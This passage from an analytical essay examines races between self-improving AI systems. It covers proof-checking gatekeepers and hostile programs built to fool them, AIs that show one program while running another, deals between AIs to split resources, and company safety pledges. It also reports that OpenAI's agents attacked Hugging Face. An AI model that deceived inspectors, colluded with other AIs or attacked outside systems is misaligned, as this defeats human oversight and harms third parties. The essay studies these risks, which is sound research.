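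But a gatekeeper doesn't have to admit every safe program. If O is the set of programs it is obliged to admit and P is the set of all safe ones, it needs a checkable set A such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The gate makes a verified improver give up the programs in P but outside A. Pérez-Acle measured this loss for a very crude rule, which admits a machine only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. The rule admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. Proofs would admit more, but the trend suggests that simple rules may exclude a larger share of safe systems as systems grow.

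Quick checks work much better on ordinary programs than on hostile ones. In Pérez-Acle's simulation of 2.2 million random programs, only 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps was enough to expose all the unsafe ones whose status was known. Pérez-Acle also wrote programs to defeat particular gatekeepers. The gatekeeper that ran each program for the full time limit was always right, while each of the seven faster ones was wrong about the program written against it, whatever the limit. A race gives unverified improvers a strong reason to produce hostile programs, so a gatekeeper would have to require proofs or run each program in full, in isolation.

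### Whether anyone could build the larger gates

Tegmark and Omohundro admit that parts of their scheme don't exist yet. They expect that most of the provable programs won't be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. AI would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They see no reason for the code to perform worse, because they think networks' great advantage is in learning rather than in running what they have learned. This claim is bold, and it is crucial in a race because developers would have a reason to run the original network wherever they could if the rewritten system were even slightly worse.

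*Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that even a small modern network is far too large for verification tools, and estimates that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Replying to the first point, Omohundro accepts that verifying today's large networks directly is unlikely to be practical, and says he therefore focuses on gatekeepers between a network and its actions. This approach is sensible, but it weakens the protection for verified improvers, because if the chips run networks that nobody has verified, an unverified improver can keep installing better networks.

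Tegmark and Omohundro's most general argument is that a computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be a way to violate the property, and a powerful enough AI may find it. This is right for a fully specified machine, but the proof may be far too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

The gates would also need to be nearly everywhere, since a country or company with chips that lack them could run any system. Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global standard, but they also worry that the first company to build superintelligence could capture its national government. According to *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, ARIA originally hoped the programme would build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers. ARIA has since dropped its plan to develop these gatekeepers.

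### Agreements between AIs

Two self-improvers can both gain by calling off a race that might destroy what they value. Suppose a verified improver has a 30 per cent chance of winning all the resources. Its rival has a 40 per cent chance of winning them with its goals intact, and a 30 per cent chance of winning them after its goals have drifted into something neither side values. If each values resources in proportion to their amount, the race is worth as much as 30 per cent of the resources to the first and 40 per cent to the second. Both would do better by agreeing to require proof and split the resources 45 to 55.

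The gain from cooperating comes from avoiding drift, so the verified improver has something to offer even though it is slower. But if the rival had only a 2 per cent chance of winning with drifted goals, cooperating would give the two a combined gain of just 0.02. Slower growth under the proof requirement could easily outweigh that gain.

Two AIs could carry out an agreement to divide resources by building a joint successor with a merged utility function, but simply adding their weighted goals can leave one of them with nothing. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, the other wants thumbtacks, and they agree to spend 45 per cent of their resources on paperclips and the rest on thumbtacks, which take the same resources to make. If the successor maximises 0.45p + 0.55t, where p and t are the numbers of paperclips and thumbtacks, it will make only thumbtacks. If it maximises p^0.45 × t^0.55 instead,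 it will divide the resources as agreed.

Each AI also needs a reason to trust the other. Programs have an advantage over people here, because they can show each other their code. Suppose that two programs each follow the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the other will cooperate, and otherwise don't". They seem likely to wait for each other forever, but Bárász, Christiano and colleagues showed in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that such programs cooperate. Let P be the statement that both cooperate, and let T be the theory that both use for their proofs:

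1. If T proves P, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.
2. T can prove the first step by analysing the two programs, so T proves □P → P.
3. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves P.

So the theorem that makes it hard for an agent to trust its successor can also help two agents trust each other. For this to work, both agents must search long enough to find the proof, and each must be sure that the other is running the code it has read.

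It is hard to be sure that a program will keep an agreement if it can rewrite itself. Self-modification helps an AI make a credible promise by building it into its code, but also lets the AI remove the promise after the code has been inspected. A verified improver might be able to prove that all its later versions will keep the agreement. An unverified improver can't, because its next version will be whatever passes its tests. It would have to start requiring proof, at least for changes that could affect the agreement, before its partner had much reason to rely on it.

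An AI could also show one program and run another. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares ways for customers to check what an AI service has run. Secure areas on a chip are fast, but the customer has to trust the manufacturer. Several providers can repeat the same computation, which works if at least one is honest. Fingerprints of a model's internal activity take little computation but provide only statistical evidence. Cryptographic proofs require no trust in the hardware but take a lot of computation.

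A weak AI may have particular trouble inspecting a strong one. Pérez-Acle shows that a short checker that is always right about the safety of programs with m bits of memory needs roughly m bits of memory itself. The weak AI could still check a proof supplied by the strong one, but the strong one would write that proof only if an agreement served its goals well enough. Hardware of the kind Tegmark and Omohundro propose, if it existed, could hold both sides to their agreement. An accidental self-improver would be a difficult partner because nobody may be able to state its goal precisely enough to merge that goal with another AI's.

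### Accepting less than proof

A cautious system could also speed up by accepting weaker guarantees. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post by Sotala and a co-author, discusses the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which hoped to work out a theory of safe AI and then build a safe AI before anybody else built an unsafe one. The post argues that a team willing to use imperfect methods would probably build AI first. Sotala and the co-author would therefore prefer a 40 per cent chance of achieving 40 per cent safety, which gives a 16 per cent chance of a safe outcome, to a 10 per cent chance of achieving complete safety.

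Yudkowsky replied that the institute had never expected perfect safety. He objected that a self-improver might modify itself a billion times, and if each modification carries an independent risk of corrupting its goals, corruption becomes almost certain. To have a 40 per cent chance of keeping its goals intact through a billion modifications, the system would need a risk below about one in a billion for each. At one in a million, it would have practically no chance. He thought people who aim for "40 per cent safety" never examine their design closely enough to notice this.

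This objection is strong if the risk stays the same. But a system can limit its total risk, as the Statistical Gödel Machine does with its error budget. However, such a budget covers only what the tests measure, and nobody has a reliable test for whether a system's goals have drifted.

As a compromise, the system could require proof only for changes that could affect its goal or its checking process, and test everything else. If a change takes an hour to write and test and another 20 hours to prove, as in the earlier example, proving only one change in 20 would cut the average time per change from 21 hours to two. This works only if the system can tell which changes are harmless to its goal. That may be feasible if the utility function is a separate piece of code, but in a trained neural network almost any change to the weights could affect what the system pursues.

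In the discussion of Sotala's post, someone asked what the backup plan was if a proof turned out to be wrong. The essayist Gwern suggested several layers of security, so that one error wouldn't be fatal. If each of three layers fails a fifth of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail at once less than 1 per cent of the time. Another commenter expected a superhuman AI to find a single flaw that defeats every layer. Yudkowsky accepted alarms as a fallback, provided developers abandon a design when an alarm goes off. He thought it suicidal to fix the visible problem and carry on, which is what developers in a race would be tempted to do.

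### Restraint by developers

AI companies now face a similar choice between caution and speed. They rely on evaluations and safeguards rather than proofs, so their behaviour can show how competition affects caution, but not how hard the proofs would be.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This condition resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leading team can take more safety precautions when it is further ahead. If every company adopted this rule and the race was close, none would pause.

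Companies could prevent this displacement by slowing down together. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* and the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, both concern the pace of development. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match that. This commitment doesn't require either company to slow down for its rivals' benefit, which may be why it was the easiest part to accept.

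In September, OpenAI also published a statement on making safety cases before training. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. It is the closest of these measures to a proof requirement because the developer has to make the argument before training, but the evidence can be incomplete and reviewers can disagree. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

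Competition hasn't eliminated caution. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even a company that stopped growing entirely for two weeks would fall only about 8 per cent behind a rival whose resources doubled every four months. A permanent proof requirement is harder to sustain because it reduces growth in every period and the loss compounds.
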